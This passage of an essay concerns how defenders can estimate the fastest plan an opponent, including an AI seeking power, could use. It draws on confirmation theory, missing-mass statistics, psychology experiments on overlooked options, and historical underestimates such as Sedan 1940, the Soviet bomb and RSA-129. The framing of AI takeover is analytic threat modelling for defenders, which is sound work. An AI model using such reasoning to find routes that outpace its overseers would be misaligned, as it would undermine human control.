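Dellsén takes *a* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.9, which makes the probability of absence after a failed search 1/(1 + 0.1 × 4), or about 71%. So a sensitive search can make something's absence probable even if it seemed improbable beforehand. If *s* were 0.1, a failed search would raise that probability only from 20% to 22%.

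Nobody can measure the sensitivity of a search for new theories directly, so Dellsén suggests four signs of it. Searchers are more likely to find a rival theory if the subject is close to everyday ways of thinking, if they are willing to consider alternatives, if they are numerous and skilled, and if they have had a long time to search. A modern theory that thousands of scientists have used for decades may therefore be safer than Fresnel's was. Dellsén compares judging such a theory by the record of older ones to forecasting rain because it rained on the last three days, even though the barometer has since risen.

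These signs also help in judging searches for plans. Suppose a broker who has handled every factory sale in a region for 20 years can't find a factory for sale there. The broker would probably know of one if it existed, so the competitor has good evidence that the rival can't buy one. Failing to find a way for an AI to seize power is much weaker evidence, because the subject is unfamiliar and few people have worked on it, none of them for long. Epoch AI complains that people have hardly studied how hard particular technologies are to build, which is a reason to think such searches have low sensitivity. RAND's failed search concerned nuclear war, so it is no evidence about other kinds of plan.

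### The No Alternatives Argument

*The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2014) proved a general result about failed searches. One of its examples is the Higgs particle. Physicists were fairly sure from the mid-1980s that it existed, decades before an experiment detected it, because they knew of no other way to make particle physics consistent.

The argument uses four variables, which have close equivalents for plans.

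| Variable | For a scientific theory | For a plan |
|---|---|---|
| *T* | The theory agrees with all past and future observations | No workable plan is faster than the best one known |
| *F* | Scientists have searched and found no alternative | Analysts have searched and found no faster plan |
| *Y* | The number of alternatives that meet the same requirements | The number of faster plans that would work |
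| *D* | How hard an alternative is to find, given the scientists' ability and resources | How hard a faster plan is to find, given the analysts' ability and resources |

The proof needs five conditions:

1. To someone who already knows *Y*, the failure *F* gives no further information about *T*.
2. *D* and *Y* are independent.
3. More alternatives never make failure more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
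4. More alternatives never make *T* more likely.
5. For at least one pair of possible values of *Y*, the smaller value makes *T* more likely and, at some level of difficulty, makes failure more likely too.

If all five conditions hold, then P(*T* | *F*) > P(*T*), so the failed search raises the probability of *T*. For every pair of possible values of *Y*, the proof multiplies the difference in the probability of *T* by the difference in the probability of failure. Both probabilities are at least as high for the smaller number of alternatives, so no product is negative, and the fifth condition ensures that at least one is positive. The result still holds for someone who thinks there may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as they are not certain of it.

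Critics have disputed several of the conditions. Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] No Alternatives Argument*, argues that a theory need not be more probable just because it has fewer rivals, since scientists don't pick theories at random. This is a serious objection to the argument about theories, but it doesn't affect the argument about plans. "No faster plan exists" means that *Y* is zero, so the first and fourth conditions hold by definition. The second condition is unnecessary, because Frederik Herzberg proved a more general version of the argument without it in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014).

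For plans, two requirements remain. The analysts must be unsure beforehand whether a faster plan exists, and they must have some chance of finding one if it does. Almost any search meets both, so failing to find a faster plan is nearly always some evidence that none exists.

### How much a failure should count

The theorem does not establish how much evidence a failure provides. Menon objects in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument* (2018) that the theorem cannot guarantee more than a negligible amount. Dawid replies in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* (2021) that the amount can be significant on assumptions that are plausible in a successful research field. The two positions are compatible. The original three authors had already written in a summary for Oxford University Press's blog that the amount might be tiny.

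They had also noticed that a failed search supports a second conclusion, that the problem is too hard for the people searching. Suppose analysts think there is a 20% chance that no plan is faster than the best one they know. They also think it equally likely that the problem is easy or hard for them. If a faster plan exists, they have a 90% chance of finding it when the problem is easy and a 10% chance when it is hard. They search and find nothing. The probabilities are now:

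| Explanation of the failure | Before the search | After it |
|---|---|---|
| No faster plan exists | 20% | 33% |
| A faster plan exists, and the problem is hard | 40% | 60% |
| A faster plan exists, and the problem is easy | 40% | 7% |

The analysts' failure to think of a faster plan has made it more probable that none exists, as the theorem requires. But most likely there is a faster plan and these analysts couldn't find it.

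Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, accepts that a failed search for alternatives cannot by itself show whether few exist or the searchers were not clever enough to find them. He thinks a field's track record can help. If theories without known rivals have usually passed later tests, rivals were probably scarce, because scientists' lack of imagination would not explain the theories' correct predictions. He says this support can be significant but never conclusive.

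Useful evidence would come from cases in which one group believed its plan was the fastest and a better planner then tried to beat it. If the better planners usually failed, analysts would have reason to trust other times that no one has beaten. At DuPont's Louisville plant, a new planning method easily beat the experienced staff's usual times, which points the other way but is only one case. Even a long record of human planners failing to beat each other would be weak evidence about a planner far more capable than any of them.

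### Searches that rule out the answer

The physicist Daniele Oriti doubts that people who look for alternatives can often justifiably say they found none. In *No alternative to proliferation* (2017), he argues that a whole scientific community never comes up with only one idea. When scientists report that an untested theory has no rivals, they have usually excluded the others, either by defining the problem narrowly or by dismissing ideas that nobody has developed yet. Their report is therefore only as reliable as their reasons for excluding those ideas.

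The factory case shows how a definition can exclude a faster plan from the search. If the competitor asks its analysts for the fastest way to *build* a factory, they may be very likely to find a fast construction plan if one exists, but they won't find the option of buying a factory, even if the competitor hires more engineers.

Dismissing undeveloped ideas is harder to avoid, because analysts cannot investigate every suggestion. But an unfamiliar plan looks worse in outline than a familiar one. Reasonable people in the 11th century would have rejected a sketch of an air conditioner as implausible. Oriti advises developing many alternatives far enough to compare them properly, including ones that currently look unpromising. Defenders who followed this advice would pay people to work on strange plans for a while before anyone rejected them. A failed search would then be stronger evidence that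 no faster plan exists, though only among plans that people can understand.

Even a perfect human search cannot rule out plans that only a more capable planner could find. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a faster plan exists which people could find, and an independent 50% chance that one exists which only a more capable planner could find. Before any search, the chance that there is no faster plan of either kind is 25%. Analysts then search with a 90% chance of finding any plan within human reach, and find nothing. The chance that no plan within human reach exists rises to 91%, and the chance that there is no faster plan at all rises to 45%. If a perfect search had found nothing, the second figure would be 50%, and further searching by people could not raise it.

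People's chance of finding a faster plan and a smarter planner's chance might not be independent. If the best known plan is already close to a physical limit on how fast any plan can work, neither will improve on it much. Repeated failures by steadily better searchers would be weak evidence that such a limit exists.

### Counting the proposals made only once

Statisticians have a method for estimating how much a search has missed. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed it while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and ecologists now use it to estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a species they haven't caught before.

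Suppose a panel makes 50 proposals for how the rival could get a factory. Many are repeats, but ten of the plans come up only once. The *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the panel's next proposal will be a new plan is the number of plans proposed exactly once, divided by the number of proposals:

10/50 = 20%.

This works because any of the 50 proposals could have come last. A proposal in that position would have been new only if it didn't appear among the other 49, which is true of ten of them. So a proposal picked at random to come last has a 20% chance of being new, and the next one should have about the same chance.

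The estimate is rough for a panel this small. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that, in the worst case, the average squared error is about 0.61/*n* for *n* proposals. With 50 proposals, that is a typical error of about 11 percentage points. The method also assumes the proposals are independent. If panel members hear each other's ideas and repeat them, fewer plans will come up only once, and the panel will seem to have covered more than it has.

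A related formula, the Good-Toulmin estimator, predicts how many new plans a longer search would produce. If the panel makes *t* times as many further proposals as it has already made, and Φ₁ plans have come up once, Φ₂ twice and so on, the expected number of new plans is

*t*Φ₁ − *t*²Φ₂ + *t*³Φ₃ − *t*⁴Φ₄ + …

Suppose the panel's 50 proposals contain 22 different plans: ten that came up once, five twice, three three times, two four times, one six times and one seven times. For another 50 proposals, *t* is 1 and the formula gives 10 − 5 + 3 − 2 − 1 + 1 = 6 new plans. For another 150, *t* is 3 and the formula gives 1,362, which is impossible because 150 proposals cannot contain more than 150 new plans. The terms with higher powers of *t* have dominated the sum. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) notes that the estimator performs well up to a doubling of the sample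 and can become unstable after that. So even for the same panel, the method can reliably predict only a little way beyond the original sample.

The 20% is also the chance of a new plan, which may not work or may not be fast. *NOVA* (2026), a paper on using AI to make discoveries, notes that some of the ideas AI systems generate are invalid, so the Good-Turing figure is only an upper limit on the chance that the next idea will be both new and valid. The paper also specifies that the estimate applies to the system as it is when it produces the sample.

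That restriction matters most for a defender. If the panel consists of construction engineers, every plan they have suggested may eventually have come up several times. The Good-Turing estimate is then zero, and the engineers are unlikely to suggest anything new. But a property broker who joins the panel could still propose buying a factory on the first day, because the broker draws on a different set of plans.

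Defenders can roughly estimate how many plans they have missed by comparing lists from two panels with different backgrounds. Suppose each panel lists 20 plans and ten appear on both lists. The second panel has found half of the first panel's plans. If it has also found about half of all plans, the total is about 40, of which the two panels have listed 30. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch. But the calculation assumes that a plan one panel misses is no harder than average for the other to find. People often overlook the same things, in which case the true total is larger. The method also can't detect plans that no human would think of, however many panels the defender hires.

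### Estimating the shortest time from a sample

Analysts may care less about how many plans they have missed than about how much faster the best of them is. Suppose workable plans take between 100 and 500 days, with their times spread evenly over that range, and analysts come across them at random. A sample of *n* plans divides the 400-day range into *n* + 1 gaps, which are equal on average. The fastest plan in the sample therefore takes, on average,

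100 + 400/(*n* + 1) days.

The fastest of nine plans takes 140 days on average, and the fastest of 99 takes 104, which is 36 days less. However many more plans the analysts collect, they cannot expect to save more than another four days.

If the analysts knew that the times were spread evenly between the minimum and 500 days, they could estimate the minimum without having found a plan that fast. When the best of *n* plans takes *m* days, the estimate is *m* − (500 − *m*)/*n*. With nine plans and a best time of 140 days, that is 140 − 360/9 = 100 days. A best time of 104 days from 99 plans also gives 100 days. A defender who needs exactly 100 days to respond could easily conclude from this agreement that there is just enough time.

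The calculation assumes that the times are spread evenly right down to the minimum. Suppose instead that one in every 1,000 of the plans that occur to these analysts is a 45-day purchase, and the other 999 are spread between 100 and 500 days as before. The chance that a sample of 99 plans contains no purchase is 0.999⁹⁹, or about 91%. So the analysts would usually see the same flattening at just over 100 days and make the same estimate, even though the true minimum was 45 days.

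If the analysts searched through 3,000 plans, their chance of missing the purchase would fall to about 5%. But a longer search helps only because they occasionally think of a purchase. If they never would, their estimate would stay at 100 days however many plans they sampled. A rival who thinks of purchases half the time would have a 99.9% chance of finding one in just ten tries.

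## Experiments on what planners leave out

A failed search for a faster plan is good evidence that none exists only if the searchers would probably have found one. Psychologists have measured how many possibilities people miss in ordinary problems and whether they notice the omissions.

### A car that won't start

Engineers who assess the safety of a nuclear plant often draw a *fault tree*, a diagram that branches into the ways something could go wrong. In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe an experiment they published in 1978, which tested whether people notice when such a diagram is incomplete. They showed college students a tree of reasons a car might fail to start. The full version had six main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. A seventh, "all other problems", covered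 the rest. The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch.

Two more groups saw trees with three of the six main branches removed. Both groups read a warning that the remaining categories probably didn't cover every possibility. Anyone who noticed what was missing should have added its share to "all other problems". The students with the full tree gave 39% to starting, ignition and mischief together, and 7.8% to other problems. A group that did not see those three branches should therefore have given other problems 46.8%, but it gave them 14%.

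Even the rise from 7.8% to 14% is mostly arithmetic. The estimates had to add up to 100%, so students who didn't notice the missing branches would have scaled up their estimates for the remaining ones. That alone would have raised the estimate for "other problems" to 7.8/0.61, or 12.8%. The table gives this figure for each group that saw a shortened tree.

| Who judged | Branches removed | People | Share given to "all other problems" | Share if nobody noticed the gap | Share if everyone allowed for it |
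|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | None | 93 | 7.8% | | |
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 29 | 14.0% | 12.8% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 26 | 22.7% | 16.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | None | 13 | 6.0% | | |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 16 | 21.5% | 9.7% | 44.1% |

The first group of students with a shortened tree hardly noticed that branches were missing. The second group did slightly better, perhaps because its tree had no battery branch, and the students with the full tree had blamed the battery more than any other cause.

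The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average, but they still missed most of what was left out of the list of reasons why cars don't start. They closed about a third of the gap between the last two columns, while the students who saw the same tree closed about 4%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. That seems a little harsh, though the size of the difference is uncertain with so few mechanics.

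A defender who could block every route on a list, and who judged like the first group of students, would put the remaining risk at 14% when a fuller list would have suggested 47%. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought starting failures of any kind were less likely than people who saw the full tree did. An incomplete list can therefore make the whole system look safer.

The 46.8% comes from other students' opinions, though, not from garage records. The full tree may also have had gaps, but the experimenters could not detect them with this method because they could only test for branches they had removed.

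### Why people overlook the gap

Slovic and colleagues explain the result by *availability*, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Examples from a branch that is out of sight don't come to mind. They had found something similar when they asked people how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. Even after allowing for the true numbers, the answers correlated with how many such deaths two newspapers had reported, at 0.89 and 0.85. The newspapers may have been following their readers' interests, but the same habit could easily affect a list of AI threats, such as RAND's three familiar routes to extinction.

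The fault-tree result has at least two other explanations. First, students may have assumed that whoever drew the tree had included everything important, leaving little for "all other problems". That would be sensible reasoning about an expert's diagram, but it would tell us little about how people judge their own lists. Second, the categories may have been ambiguous. The full tree puts defective wiring under ignition, but someone who never saw that branch could reasonably count it as a battery problem, since the battery branch includes loose connections. The missing probability would then have gone to another branch without anyone forgetting anything.

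Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three explanations. They varied the credibility of the tree's cover story. To isolate availability, they watched people think up causes of failure, and to measure ambiguity, they watched people sort causes into categories. Participants had clear ideas about what a credible tree should look like, but credibility explained none of the error. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguity made the problem worse where the tree's designers had failed to remove that ambiguity.

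Forgetting is part of the effect, though some of the original numbers may overstate it. Ambiguity can also mislead people who estimate how long plans would take. If every example in a list's "acquire a factory" category is a construction project, an analyst may file a purchase there and give it a construction project's duration.

A longer list of attack routes can also bias estimates. Psychologists have found that people tend to judge a category more likely when someone spells out its contents, even if those contents were always part of it. A defender who splits one unlikely attack into 20 variants may therefore overestimate the danger. Adding routes helps defenders find the fastest one, but it doesn't guarantee a better estimate of how likely an attack is.

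### A shortage of parking

The fault-tree studies used lists that someone else had made, but planners usually have to make their own. The psychologist Charles Gettys and his laboratory at the University of Oklahoma spent several years measuring how well people do this. Gettys's report to the US Navy, *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* (1983), describes the experiments, which led to a journal article by Gettys, Pliske and colleagues, *An evaluation of human act generation performance* (1987).

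The university was short of parking spaces. Gettys asked students to imagine representing their fellow students on the parking committee and to write down every solution they could think of, good or bad, with no time limit. The researchers then combined the answers into one list, grouped variations of the same idea, and had people rate how useful each option would be.

The typical student proposed about 11 solutions. Four or so would have done more good than harm, and only two or three scored above 45, on a scale where the best option scored 100. The combined list contained 25 options that good. These were the top ten:

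| Option | Rating | Students who thought of it |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the campus trolley and transit services | 100 | 7% |
| Build a high-rise car park | 77.5 | 63% |
| Mark out more small-car spaces in student car parks | 60 | 7% |
| Have employees park further out and take the trolley | 60 | 3% |
| Build car parks around the town and run a shuttle | 57.5 | 3% |
| Make parking permits cheaper for people who share cars | 55 | 10% |
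| Advertise the advantages of bicycles and motorcycles | 55 | 7% |
| Offer more afternoon and evening courses | 51 | 10% |
| Give students some of the service vehicles' spaces | 50 | 3% |
| Use spare land around the fraternities | 50 | 10% |

The last column adds up to 1.2, so the average student thought of 1.2 of these ten. More than half of that came from the high-rise car park, which the student newspaper was publicizing heavily at the time. The results were very similar for a second problem, finding housing for a Canadian friend who had no money, credit or permission to work.

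The ratings measure how useful an option seemed, not how soon it would work, so the experiment does not show that the missed options were faster. Some probably were. For example, 93% of the students didn't think of small-car spaces, which a crew could mark out in a few days, while a high-rise car park takes a long time to build. Whether a few extra spaces would count as solving the problem depends on how the committee had worded its goal.

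Every option on the combined list came from a student, so the experiment also does not measure what people cannot think of. Gettys points out that the list would have grown if more students had taken part, so the 25 good options are a minimum. An opponent that knew everything the students had written would have had about ten times as many good options as the typical student, without thinking of any new ones. A more inventive opponent might have had others as well, but the experiment does not show how many.

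### Are short lists a mistake?

*Skill-based differences in option generation in a complex task* (2011) describes models of decision-making in which successful people come up with a few courses of action and typically choose the first, which is often the best. It also describes other research on experts that links success with the ability to produce and rank relevant options. A short list of options may therefore be a sign of skill, at least for someone who has to act.

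A rival who needs a factory can stop at the first good plan, but an analyst estimating how soon the rival could have one needs to find the fastest plan, which people might think of only after ten others. Years of making quick, successful decisions could even be poor preparation for this, because they reward people for stopping early.

Gettys's students were not professional planners, and no one specializes in the problem they were given. But the finding does not depend on one group of students. *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, a paper on whether experts do better, notes that several studies had replicated the basic result, and cites work by Pitz, Sachs and Heerboth (1980) and by the Oklahoma laboratory itself.

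### How complete people think their lists are

In a follow-up study, Gettys asked students who had finished their lists how many good solutions they had missed. The median answers from three groups were between 2.5 and 3. A typical student had found two or three good options and so, in effect, believed the list was about half complete, when by the researchers' count it was about a tenth complete.

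The comparison is rough, because the students decided what counted as good while the researchers used a cutoff of 45 points. Still, different definitions are unlikely to explain a fivefold difference. Gettys suggests that the memory processes that fail to produce an option also fail when people estimate how many options are missing. He compares the problem to high blood pressure, which the sufferer doesn't notice.

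His laboratory found the same overconfidence when people had to think of possible explanations instead of solutions. Each person suggested some hypotheses and estimated how probable they were. When the researchers combined the hypotheses and used everyone's estimates unadjusted, the probabilities added up to 5.04 instead of 1. Each person had assigned far too much probability to the few hypotheses on their own list, leaving too little for everyone else's.

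Experts can also be too sure of a numerical estimate. Slovic and colleagues recount how Hynes and Vanmarcke asked seven internationally known engineers to predict the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail. Each engineer also gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the seven ranges contained it. If the engineers had been well calibrated and their errors independent, all seven would miss about once in 128 tries. Their errors were probably not independent, since they were all judging the same embankment and may have made the same mistake. A defender who asks seven specialists how long a hostile plan would take has the same problem, because their agreement may come from a shared assumption about how the opponent would act.

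### Attempts to get better lists

Paying people to try harder helped little when Gettys repeated the parking experiment. One group could earn up to a dollar for each solution, depending on its quality, another earned about 50 cents for every solution, good or bad, and a third got no bonus. The students paid for quality did no better than those who got no bonus. Those paid for quantity did somewhat better, but a typical student in every group still found only two or three of at least 25 good options. So the students were probably not holding back. The small gain from paying for quantity suggests that people who reject their own ideas too early may lose some good ones.

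Training reduces overconfidence but does not eliminate it. In one of Slovic and colleagues' experiments, people said which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. More than half of their answers came with odds above 50 to 1. Another group, which first heard a 20-minute lecture about probability and overconfidence, gave odds of 50 to 1 or more on only about a third of the questions. They got just 83% of those right, when they should have got 98% right at 50 to 1. A similar lecture might persuade analysts to trust their lists less, but they still would not know what the lists left out.

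Prompts can help people think of possibilities they would otherwise leave out. The full fault tree worked as a prompt, since students who saw it gave 39% of failures to three branches that other students almost ignored when those branches weren't shown. A planner could similarly use a checklist with headings such as "build", "buy", "lease" and "steal". But the checklist brings to mind only the kinds of plan its author thought of, and the fault-tree results suggest that people who use it will underestimate what it leaves out. A checklist without "buy" might make a competitor more confident that its rival has to build.

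Combining lists has the most promise for finding options that people can think of. Suppose ten students work separately on the parking problem, and each thinks of the top ten options with the frequencies in the table. An option that a student finds with probability *p* appears on at least one of the ten lists with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰.

For the trolley, with *p* = 0.07, the chance that at least one of ten students finds it is 52%. Adding up these chances for all ten options gives 5.3, so ten students together would find on average 5.3 of the ten best options, compared with 1.2 for one student.

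Finding the rarest options takes many more people. A university would need 76 students for a 90% chance of finding an option that occurs to 3% of students. That number is approximate, because the percentages are consistent with a group of about 30 students, in which 3% would be one person. The students would also have to write their lists before talking to each other, because otherwise they might all focus on the high-rise car park.

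If an option would never occur to anyone on the panel, *p* is zero and so is the result, however large the panel is. An outsider might still suggest the option, and then it matters whether the panel can see its value. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) studied a similar situation by examining the importance of objectives that people overlook but later acknowledge as relevant to them.

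## Past estimates of an opponent's speed, compared with what happened

Gettys's students had little at stake when they listed ways to get more parking. Army staffs and intelligence agencies have far more reason to think hard about what an opponent could do. For some of their estimates, archives contain records of both the reasoning and the outcome.

Estimates of this kind can fail because analysts misjudge how long a step takes, include a step the opponent can skip, or lack a fact, such as how much of the work the opponent has already done.

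### The German crossing of the Meuse

In the spring of 1940, French commanders expected Germany to attack mainly through central Belgium. Further south, the wooded hills of the Ardennes lay in front of the river Meuse and the town of Sedan. French planners had concluded that an army would need five to nine days to cross the Ardennes and at least two weeks to reach the Meuse.

In late April, French headquarters studied what would happen if the Germans made Sedan their main target. Marty (2021), in *Le désastre de Mai 1940*, recalls writing the first half of the study as an intelligence officer. He concluded that several armoured divisions could reach the Meuse within 48 hours and attack at once. An operations officer, an artilleryman, then took over and decided that the Germans would need several more weeks to bring up enough guns to break the French position. Marty protested that the Germans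 had not fought that way in Poland, but he obtained only a short caveat that the estimate held "subject to technical surprise".

The Germans invaded on 10 May. Their tanks reached the Meuse after about 57 hours, and their infantry began to cross on the afternoon of 13 May, the fourth day. A week later the German army was at the Channel.

The artilleryman may have been right about the guns. Heinz Guderian, the general who led the attack at Sedan, could get few of his guns there because the roads behind the German tanks were so crowded. He didn't wait for them. According to the historian Bevin Alexander, in a passage reproduced on the blog Isegoria, Guderian planned to use dive bombers as artillery. He wanted a few aircraft over the French positions before and during the crossing, making real and fake attacks. These had to make the defenders take cover while the infantry crossed the river,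 which didn't require destroying much.

The operations officer had counted time for a step that the Germans could skip. They had to suppress the French fire, but they could use aircraft instead of heavy guns, although aircraft were an imperfect substitute. According to an account on the website Weapons and Warfare, the French shot up most of one division's boats before the Germans could get them into the water, and the crossing there succeeded mainly because a few individuals took the initiative. The plan might have failed on another day, but a defender estimating the minimum time an attack could take has to include risky plans that could work, and the French left this one out.

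The planners who allowed five to nine days for crossing the Ardennes had also misjudged how long the crossing would take. That put their estimate off by a few days, compared with several weeks for their mistake about artillery.

Marty told this story long afterwards, and in it he was right and a colleague was wrong, but other French officers had reached similar figures. In 1938, General André-Gaston Prételat ran an exercise in which a German force attacked through the Ardennes. He concluded that the Germans would need at most 60 hours to reach the Meuse and a day to cross it, which was almost exactly right. The French side lost so badly in the exercise that people questioned whether to publish the result, for fear of damaging morale.

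Some French officers had foreseen a fast attack, but the operations officer rejected the faster timing when Marty presented it. *Trying Not to Lose It*, a 2023 article from Marine Corps University, criticizes the Allied planners for preparing only for the enemy's most likely course of action.

### The first Soviet atomic bomb

After the United States used atomic bombs in August 1945, its government wanted to know how long it would remain the only country with them. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. The historians Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, and Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, have traced the American forecasts. General Leslie Groves, who appears twice in the table, had run the American bomb project.

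| Date of estimate | Who made it | When they expected a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| September 1945 | Groves | In about 10 years |
| November 1945 | Groves | In 15 to 20 years, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy |
| 1946 | The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz | In about 5 years |
| October 1946 | CIA analysts | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| June 1947 | CIA analysts | January 1950 at the very earliest |
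| December 1947 | CIA analysts | Almost certainly not before 1951, and probably not before 1953 |
| July 1948 to August 1949 | CIA analysts | Mid-1950 at the earliest, mid-1953 most probably |

As Steury remarks, the CIA's projections became more precise and less accurate. The analysts issued the last one five days before the test.

The June 1947 report called January 1950 "the absolute lower limit" for a Soviet bomb. The analysts based this date on the American timeline. They believed that the Soviets had, at best, a very small experimental reactor, like the one the Americans had first run in December 1942. The Americans had tested a bomb 31 months later, in July 1945. At the same pace, the Soviets would test one 31 months after June 1947, in January 1950.

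The Soviet test came four months before this limit, even though the Soviets had worked no faster than the Americans. Their first reactor started in December 1946, 32 months before the test. The analysts had estimated the duration almost correctly but used the wrong starting date.

They got the starting date wrong partly because of what they believed about uranium. An Anglo-American body called the Combined Development Trust had been buying up the world's supply. In a secret letter, Groves (1945) reported that the Trust's countries controlled 97% of the output from countries then producing uranium. He thought the Soviets probably couldn't use their own poor ore "unless costs of production are completely disregarded". Stalin did disregard the costs, so the Soviets could do without rich ore by spending more than Groves assumed anyone would. The limit Groves saw was set by a budget, as DuPont's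 crash durations were.

The CIA had evidence that should have warned it. From late 1946, an informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was making very pure calcium, which is useful for extracting uranium metal from ore, and sending it to the Soviet Union. By January 1947 the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, which could yield up to 60 tons of uranium metal. The United States produced 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. Steury writes that nobody could have had a non-nuclear use for as much as the plant was shipping.

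In the same June 1947 report, the analysts noted that the calcium seemed to point to two large plutonium reactors, but objected that the Soviets did not have enough uranium ore for such a project. Their lower bound rested on the same assumption about ore, so they were using that assumption to dismiss the best evidence against the bound. Their ore figures came from prewar geological surveys, and the Soviets were already mining new deposits in the Urals.

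Groves had a different reason for his much longer estimates. He doubted that Soviet industry could build the factories. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, describes a meeting in June 1945 at which American industrialists told him and other officials how long the Soviets would take to copy their plants:

- A plutonium plant like the one at Hanford would take at least four or five years, even with the basic plans, according to the president of DuPont.
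- An electromagnetic plant for separating uranium would take at least three years, with help from German scientists, according to the president of Westinghouse.
- A gas diffusion plant, which also separates uranium, would take at least ten years without American knowledge, according to the vice president of Union Carbide.

In principle, any one of these plants could supply a bomb, so the minimum time depended on the quickest of them, and the ten years for gas diffusion should not have counted. Four years from the meeting was June 1949, and the Soviets tested a plutonium bomb that August. The DuPont estimate was a little long, since the plant had to be running well before the test, but it was far closer than the 15 to 20 years that Groves gave the Senate.

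Houghton blames "mirror-imaging", the assumption that the Soviets would do everything as the Americans had. Analysts made this assumption about particular materials too. A plutonium reactor of that period needed either heavy water or pure graphite. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* describes how the CIA followed Soviet production of heavy water without knowing that the Soviets had chosen graphite.

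The forecasters also left out spying. The Soviets had several well-placed agents inside the American project. Gordin writes that Groves, who knew the most about this, seems not to have considered spying. Steury found that CIA analysts still thought in 1950 that the Soviets had gained nothing from it. Burr (2009), introducing a collection of declassified documents on the test, estimates that spying saved the Soviets a year or two. By that estimate, the test would have come between August 1950 and August 1951 without the spies. That is inside the range the CIA gave in 1946, and it includes the date that Bethe and Seitz expected. Spying alone could account for the error in the better estimates, but not for the error in Groves's estimate of 15 to 20 years.

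Gordin adds that people with more access to secrets tended to give longer estimates. Groves knew how much construction the project had required and how little uranium was left for anyone else. Both difficulties slowed the Soviets down, but Groves hadn't allowed for a government that could force an impoverished country to put the bomb first. Gordin thinks the physicists came closer partly because they were thinking about the physics, which was the one part of the work that state terror could not speed up.

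After the test, the CIA's director told Congress that the agency had been wrong by only "a few months". He could say this because his analysts had given two dates, an earliest date that was about ten months too late and a most probable date that was almost four years too late. A defender who prepared for the most probable date would have had a much worse surprise than one who prepared for the earliest.

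### A code that should have lasted 40 quadrillion years

In 1977, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published a coded message in *Scientific American* and offered $100 to anyone who could read it. They had encrypted it with RSA, a method they had just invented that relies on the difficulty of factoring, which means finding the prime numbers that multiply together to make a given number. As far as anyone knew, reading the message required factoring a 129-digit number.

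Rivest estimated that factoring a 125-digit number of this kind would take 40 quadrillion years, even on a machine that could multiply two such numbers and take a remainder every nanosecond. *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage* (Atkins, Graff and colleagues, 1995) reports that a team factored the 129-digit number in April 1994, after less than 220 days of collecting data and 45 hours of calculation on a large parallel computer.

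The opponent here was anyone who wanted to read the message, and the steps were multiplications. Rivest's figure comes to about 1.3 × 10³³ of them. He no longer remembered how he had arrived at it, but Atkins and colleagues suspect he had in mind a method by John Pollard, probably the fastest with a published analysis at the time. That method needs about 4√*p* multiplications to find a prime factor *p*, which is at most 1.3 × 10³² for a 63-digit prime. Rivest may therefore have miscounted the zeros and should have said four quadrillion years, though the difference would hardly have mattered.

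The team used the quadratic sieve, a method that finds factors by searching for two square numbers whose difference is a multiple of the number to be factored. For example, 91 = 10² − 3² = (10 − 3) × (10 + 3), so its factors are 7 and 13. For the 129-digit number, the team collected over eight million partial results and combined them to make the squares. About 600 volunteers on more than 1,600 computers produced some 80% of the results, and several large parallel computers produced the rest.

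Better methods and better computers both contributed, and the published figures allow a rough estimate of how much each did. Atkins and colleagues measure work in mips years. One mips year is the work a computer does in a year at a million instructions per second. They rate Rivest's imaginary machine at about 3 million mips. The factoring took 4,000 to 6,000 mips years in under 220 days, so all the computers together averaged about 8,300 mips. The table shows how long each method would take on Rivest's machine and on the combined computers.

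| Method | Rivest's imaginary machine | The computers used in 1993–94 |
|---|---|---|
| The one behind the 1977 estimate | 40 quadrillion years | 14 quintillion years |
| Elliptic curve method, invented later | 2 months | 60 years or more |
| Quadratic sieve, also later | Less than a day | Less than 220 days |

Atkins and colleagues call their mips figures "energetic handwaving", because the sieve depends on a computer's memory as much as on its processor. Better methods account for the entire difference from Rivest's estimate, a factor of more than 10¹⁷, and that conclusion would hold even if the mips figures were well off. Computing power contributed nothing, because Rivest had already assumed a machine hundreds of times as fast as all the team's computers combined.

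Faster computers did matter. A one-mips computer, a respectable machine in 1977, would have needed about 5,000 years to factor the number even with the quadratic sieve. The new methods reduced the computation enough that volunteers could do most of it on ordinary computers.

Rivest had stated that the 40 quadrillion years applied to "the best factoring algorithm known", so a better algorithm could beat it. According to Atkins and colleagues, the inventors nevertheless felt confident that the message would "never be recovered". Nobody had proved that factoring required anything like 10³³ multiplications, and AI systems have recently broken other limits in computing that also rested on experience rather than proof.

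People predicted factoring times very well when the method stayed the same. One group had factored a 116-digit number in about 400 mips years and calculated that 120 digits would take 950. It took 825. The same extrapolation from 120 digits to 129 gave 4,200 mips years, at the low end of what the team spent. Atkins and colleagues similarly estimated that factoring a 512-bit number (about 155 digits), the size RSA users then relied on, would take at least 500,000 mips years with their own method. They warned that this estimate might be a poor guide to the real difficulty because a newer method was overtaking theirs.

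### The missile gap

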